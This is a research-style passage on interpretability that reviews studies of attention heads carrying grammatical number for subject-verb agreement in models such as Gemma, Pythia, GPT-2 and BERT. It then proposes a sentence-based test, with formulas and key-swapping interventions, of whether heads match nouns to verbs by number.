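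*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for queries and keys by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only to estimate how the new weights affect the output. In the example, this would give the correct weights of 0.018 and 0.963. The gradient estimate can still be wrong, because later layers may not respond linearly to such a large change. The estimates are therefore most useful for choosing which heads to patch in full, and a low estimate from the uncorrected method is not a good reason to leave a head out.

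## Grammatical number as a test case

Several studies have traced subject-verb agreement in language models to a few attention heads, which carry the subject's number to the point where the model predicts the verb. These studies do not show that any head uses number to choose which noun to attend to, which is how the invented head linked "were" to "keys".

### Heads that carry the subject's number

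Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, looked for the parts of Gemma 2B that produce subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. Their English prompts came in pairs that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "executive" or "executives". A relative clause followed the subject, and the model had to choose between "has" and "have". They copied each head's output at the last token from one prompt into the other. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb.

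This head's output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer responded to that direction. It promoted words like "are" and "were" when its activation was positive, and words like "is" and "has" when it was negative. In Spanish sentences, adding the direction found in English to the head's output turned singular verbs into plural ones, and subtracting it did the reverse. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a similar head.

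In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1b on prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They measured what they call the agreement gap, which is the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. By coincidence, the most important head was again head 7 in layer 13. The table shows the gap on 192 test pairs after the researchers replaced all or part of this head's output, either with its average or with its value from the prompt with the opposite grammatical number.

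| Replaced part of the head's output | Gap with the average | Gap with the other prompt's value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| All 256 dimensions | 1.15 | −1.25 |
| One learned direction | 1.01 | −1.50 |
| The other 255 dimensions | 3.64 | 3.71 |

A single direction therefore accounts for the head's whole effect on agreement. The researchers describe a circuit in which ten neurons at the subject strengthen the number signal, the head moves it to the last word, and eight neurons there turn it into a preference for one verb form. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 moved most of the signal instead. In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the leading head usually differed from run to run.

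When the researchers ablated attention at the subject, the gap fell only from 3.48 to 3.43. This result is not evidence about routing, because they replaced only what the subject token takes in from itself. The queries at the last word and the keys they are compared with stayed in place, so the result does not show what those queries and keys match.

### Where these heads attend

Patching a head's output cannot separate routing (where the head attends) from transport (what information it moves), so we also need the attention patterns and the effects of single attention edges. Neither suggests that heads search specifically for a singular or a plural noun.

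In Gemma 2B, the main head attended broadly to the context rather than specifically to the subject. It could still pick up the subject's number because by the middle layers this information had also reached "that" and the verb of the relative clause. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues patched one edge at a time. The edge from the subject had an effect of 0.380 and the edge from the preposition "to" 0.184, compared with 0.016 for the intervening noun and at most 0.002 for the articles. The preposition edge's effect was only 0.001 at step 2,000, early in training. "To" has no number of its own, so a head that takes the subject's number from it is not simply matching plural nouns, though its key at "to" could still contain the number copied from the subject.

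*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 languages. The prompts followed the pattern "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", translated into each language, and the model had to supply the verb's ending. The researchers patched the outputs of heads and examined the attention of the 20 heads with the largest effects. In languages where the verb changes with the subject, these heads gave 0.291 of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 0.177 in languages where it does not.

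This difference suggests that the pronoun matters more to these heads when the verb has to agree with it. It does not show whether the heads attended to the pronoun because of its number, since each prompt contained only one pronoun, with no alternative of a different number. Gidi and colleagues say they studied the routing component of agreement, but they use "routing" for the whole transfer of information between tokens, including its content.

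*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) intervened on weights instead of outputs. The study trained a mask to select neurons within one attention or feed-forward block so that the block's output separated singular from plural subjects. In GPT-2 small, removing the neurons selected in the attention block of layer 6 made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with two intervening nouns, which the mask was not trained on. Removing random sets of neurons of the same size did not have this effect.

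These neurons are columns of the block's weight matrices, so the selected set can include parts of the queries, keys and values. Lepori and colleagues removed all the selected neurons at once, but in an experiment on arithmetic they removed only the part of a circuit that lay in a single matrix. Removing only the query and key parts of the agreement circuit would test whether layer 6's attention pattern depends on number. The method did not find an agreement circuit in GPT-2 medium.

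Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, searched the queries and keys more directly by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, including on the queries, keys and values of its heads. Removing plural features at a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, so the model uses these features. They did not find a feature that makes a head attend to the subject. Of the query features they tested, 11.04% weakened the connection to the subject by more than half, but so did 11.62% of random vectors. The result doesn't support routing by number or by subjecthood, though it comes from one small model and one way of dividing its queries into features, so the method could have missed a match.

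### Before the verb appears

In all of these experiments the model is predicting the verb, which limits how number could guide attention. In "The keys to the cabinet", the verb is not yet in the text, so the query comes from "cabinet", which is singular. A head that compared this number with the numbers of the nouns would favour "cabinet" over the subject, "keys". If both nouns were plural, the comparison would not distinguish them. Matching on the last word's number therefore never helps the head find the subject in a sentence like this one.

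The head could instead match on the subject's number if an earlier layer had already copied it to "cabinet". That layer would have had to find the number without this match, for example by using position or recognising the subject. Once the number is at "cabinet", the model has the information it needs to choose the verb, and a second search could only reinforce the signal. Training then does little to favour a head that finds the subject by number, so it is unsurprising that the studies mostly found transport.

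A later head could still work this way. In Gemma 2B, head 4 in layer 17 had the second-largest effect and attended mainly to the subject noun. The head in layer 13 had already written the subject's number at the last token, so the later head's query could contain it. In Pythia-1b, head 2 in layer 15 is a similar candidate, two layers after the main number head. Neither study tested whether these queries depend on number.

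Predicting a pronoun raises the same issue. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) used prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which a model may continue with "them". Contrasting prompts replaced "her sister" with "her bike", which makes "her" more likely. The researchers found heads that identify a group of entities and send information about it to the last token. Other heads at the last token attend to the entities the pronoun will refer to and directly affect which pronoun the model predicts.

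Matching before the pronoun would require this kind of arrangement. However, the prompts do not vary grammatical number, since "Mary and her sister" and "Mary and her bike" would both take a plural verb. They differ in whether the two entities form a natural group and in whether the second is a person or an object. A head that responds differently to the two prompts may be responding to either difference.

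### Once the text contains the verb

In "The keys to the cabinet were", the query at "were" can get its plural number directly from the word. The head can then compare this with each noun's grammatical number. The same is true of a pronoun like "themselves".

Some theories of human reading assume a search of this kind. In cue-based retrieval, a verb's features serve as cues for finding its subject in memory, and other nouns with matching features interfere. Readers can treat "The key to the cabinets were" as less wrong than it is because "cabinets" matches the plural verb. Psychologists call this agreement attraction. According to *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), the effect is reliable only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical.

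Attention would be a natural way for a language model to carry out such a search. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a model with a single attention head that learned to link verbs to their subjects without being explicitly trained to. Measures of retrieval difficulty based on its attention reproduced interference effects from an experiment with human readers. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) applies the idea to larger, BERT-like models by measuring the attention from the verb to both nouns.

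The most relevant result is from *Open Sesame* (2019), which scores how far a verb's attention in BERT fails to single out the right noun. A score of 0 is ideal, and equal attention to the candidates gives 1. The averages were close to 1, so BERT's attention as a whole hardly singled out the subject. But scores were significantly higher when the distracting noun matched the subject in number, which would be expected if number helped to attract attention. This is a correlation in attention patterns, not an intervention. BERT's token representations also include information from later words, so the verb may have changed the nouns' keys as well as its own query.

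For GPT-2 small, the evidence is weaker and mixed. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) searched for heads that help the model continue "Alice" with "walks" and "Alice and Bob" with "walk". Africa then examined the attention of 12 heads on four short sentences, pairing each subject with each verb form. One group of heads attended to the subject, and their attention changed noticeably between singular and plural subjects. Another group's attention changed only slightly. Changing the verb form had little effect overall.

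None of this is strong evidence for or against matching. "Alice and Bob" has two more words than "Alice", and extra words redistribute attention even if the score for "Alice" stays the same. Africa points out that the heads may also simply attend to the first token. Changing only the verb is a better comparison because it keeps the keys of the earlier words fixed, but four sentences are far too few to rule out an effect.

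### Plural as the marked form

The invented head treated singular and plural as opposite ends of one direction, so two singular words matched as strongly as two plural ones. Real models may represent number less symmetrically. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that features for singular nouns and verbs affected agreement less than the corresponding plural features. They suggest that Pythia-70M marks plurals and represents singular as the absence of a mark. The ten subject neurons in Pythia-1b fit this description. Their average activations ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 on plural nouns but were close to zero on singular nouns and non-nouns.

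Suppose that a plural word has strength 1 along the number direction and a singular word has strength 0. The product of the two strengths is 1 only if both the verb and the noun are plural. A head that matched number this way would shift attention towards "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets were", but "was" would give it no preference for either noun. Human agreement attraction shows the same imbalance. The similarity suggests a hypothesis but is not evidence that any head works this way. A constant part of the query that disfavours plurals could also restore a preference for singular nouns after "was".

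The model represents singular and plural more evenly at the end of the circuit. At the last word, Pythia-1b has separate neurons that respond to singular and to plural subjects, while the neuron in Gemma 2B distinguishes them by the sign of its activation. An experiment should therefore report results for singular and plural verbs separately instead of only their average.

### Sentences for a full test

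The following test is a proposal, not an experiment from the literature. It covers four possible explanations for why a given head attends from a verb to a noun: the noun matches the verb in number, the noun is the verb's subject, the noun is in a certain position, or the noun is plural.

The test sentences have to vary the number of the subject, the intervening noun and the verb independently, which means including ungrammatical sentences. The distance between the intervening noun and the verb also matters. In *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023), both people and neural networks made more mistakes when the intervening noun was closer to the verb, with sentence length held constant. A head that attends more to nearby nouns could easily be mistaken for one that attends to the wrong noun because of its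 number.

Two sentence types with the same word positions can separate subjecthood from position:

- The doctors near the guard know
- The doctors that the guard knows

In both, the nouns are the second and fifth words and the verb is the sixth. The verb's subject is the first noun when the sentence uses "near" and the second noun when it uses "that". The table shows which noun should get the higher score from the verb under each explanation. The predictions for position assume that the head gives nearer nouns higher scores.

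| Sentence | Matches in number | Is the subject | Is nearest | Is plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors near the guard know | doctors | doctors | guard | doctors |
| The doctors near the guard knows | guard | doctors | guard | doctors |
| The doctor near the guards knows | doctor | doctor | guards | guards |
| The doctor near the guards know | guards | doctor | guards | guards |
| The doctors near the guards know | no difference | doctors | guards | no difference |
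| The doctors that the guards know | no difference | guards | guards | no difference |
| The doctors that the guard know | doctors | guard | guard | doctors |

If the model marks only plurals, the matching column should show no difference, or a smaller one, after "knows".

In a left-to-right model, only the query differs between the first two rows. The comparison between "near" and "that" is almost as well controlled, because the key at "doctors" is the same in both sentences. If the head attends more to a different noun, the cause must be the query or the second noun's key.

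### Measuring the match in the scores

The first measurement uses attention scores, or differences between scores recovered from the attention weights. Let $D$ be the score of the first noun minus the score of the second. We measure it for both verb forms, once with "doctors … guard" (PS, plural then singular) and once with "doctor … guards" (SP). The strength of the number match is

$$m = \tfrac{1}{8}\Big[\big(D^{PS}_{\text{know}} - D^{PS}_{\text{knows}}\big) - \big(D^{SP}_{\text{know}} - D^{SP}_{\text{knows}}\big)\Big]$$

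A constant preference for a position, for subjects or for plurals is the same after both verb forms, so it cancels within each inner bracket. If "know" simply attends further back than "knows", that difference cancels between the brackets. For the corresponding sentences about keys and cabinets, the invented head's $D$ values are 4, −4, −4 and 4, so $m = 2$, which is the strength of its number term.

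Next, we can check whether number directions account for this value. Let $u$ be half the difference between the average query of plural verbs and that of singular verbs. Let $w$ be half the difference between the average keys of plural and singular nouns. Then

$$m \approx \frac{u \cdot w}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad g \approx \frac{\bar q \cdot w}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average query over both verb forms and $g$ is the head's constant preference for plurals. The directions should come from different words than those in the test sentences. Queries and keys need separate directions, because Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on different ones for the number of verbs and of nouns. If $u \cdot w$ gives a much smaller value than the measured $m$, the verbs and nouns may be matching on something more specific than number. In a model with rotary position encoding, the calculation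 has to include the rotation for each noun's distance from the verb.

Before drawing conclusions from a value near zero, researchers should use a probe to confirm that the vectors entering the head's query and key matrices contain number. It is also best to choose candidate heads using one set of words and measure them on another.

### Swapping number between two keys

The scores can show that changing the verb changes the head's preference, but not that the nouns' number is the cause. To test this, we swap only the components of the two nouns' keys along $w$, as Lee and colleagues did with categories and list positions, and leave the values unchanged. The key at "doctors" then encodes singular and the key at "guard" encodes plural, but the head still carries the original information from each noun.

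For the invented head, the swap changes $D$ from 4 to −4 after a plural verb and from −4 to 4 after a singular one. A head that favours plurals regardless of the verb would shift towards the second noun in both cases. A head that uses only subjecthood or position would hardly change. Repeating the swap in "The doctors near the guards know" is a useful check, because $D$ should hardly change when both keys are plural and have almost the same number part.

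The key at the second noun may also contain the first noun's number, since information about the subject spreads to later tokens. Estimating $w$ separately for each position, using sentences in which the two nouns' numbers vary independently, distinguishes the two numbers on average.

Random subspaces of the same dimension can serve as controls if swapping them changes the keys by the same amount. A stricter control is to swap directions that distinguish "doctors" from "guards", which are both plural. If this changes the scores just as much, and the effect also reverses with the verb's number, the supposed number direction is not specific to number.

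### Effects on the model's output

The verb is already in the text, so to test whether the model uses the match, we need a next word that depends on which noun the verb attended to. Timkey and Linzen's sentences about flowers and beds would work. After "The flowers by the bed are", the model can continue with "blooming" or "made". If it uses the match, swapping number between the keys should make "blooming" less likely and "made" more likely.

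The effect will probably be small even if the match is real. Timkey and Linzen saw only a modest effect when they forced four heads to attend entirely to the wrong noun, and swapping number alone may move much less attention. The test would need many sentences and should change all heads that match number at once. A second run should also freeze later heads to detect self-repair. If the scores change but the output does not in either run, the heads match number, but the match has no measurable effect on the output in these sentences.

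### Repeating the test on other sentences

A result from one sentence type may not hold for others. Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of their circuit in Pythia-1b with those from the prompt with the other grammatical number, which moved the agreement gap 83% of the way to that prompt's gap. Longer noun phrases and extra opening words barely changed this figure, but it fell to 42% when an adverb came between the last noun and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

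Irregular nouns such as "men" and "children" would test whether the head responds to number or to the ending "-s". Reflexive pronouns would test whether it responds to number in general or only to verbs. In "The doctors near the guard hurt themselves", the query at "themselves" is plural even though "hurt" has the same form for singular and plural subjects. "They" is less suitable because it can also refer to one person.

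The table lists results that would count against each explanation as the main reason for a head's attention.

| Explanation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The noun matches the verb in number | $m$ stays near zero after both verb forms, and swapping the number parts of the keys changes the scores no more than the controls do |
| The noun is the subject | With two plural nouns, the head prefers the same noun after "near" and after "that" |
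| The noun is in a certain position | With two plural nouns, the head prefers different nouns after "near" and after "that" |
| The noun is plural | The swap moves attention in opposite directions after "know" and "knows", or has no effect beyond the controls |

Several explanations can be partly true of one head. For example, a head might score subjects 3 points higher and nouns that match the verb's number 1 point higher. It would then usually attend to the subject even when the verb has the wrong number. Its order of preferences in the first table would suggest that it responds only to subjecthood, and we could detect the effect of matching only from $m$ and the swap. A negative result applies only to the heads and sentences tested.

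With one change, the design also works for heads that act before the verb. In "The doctors near the guard", we could take the query of Gemma 2B's head 4 in layer 17 at "guard" and replace only the part that contains the subject's number with the corresponding part from "The doctor near the guard", leaving the keys and values unchanged. If the head matches on the number that layer 13 has brought to that position, its score for "doctors" should fall relative to its score for "guard".
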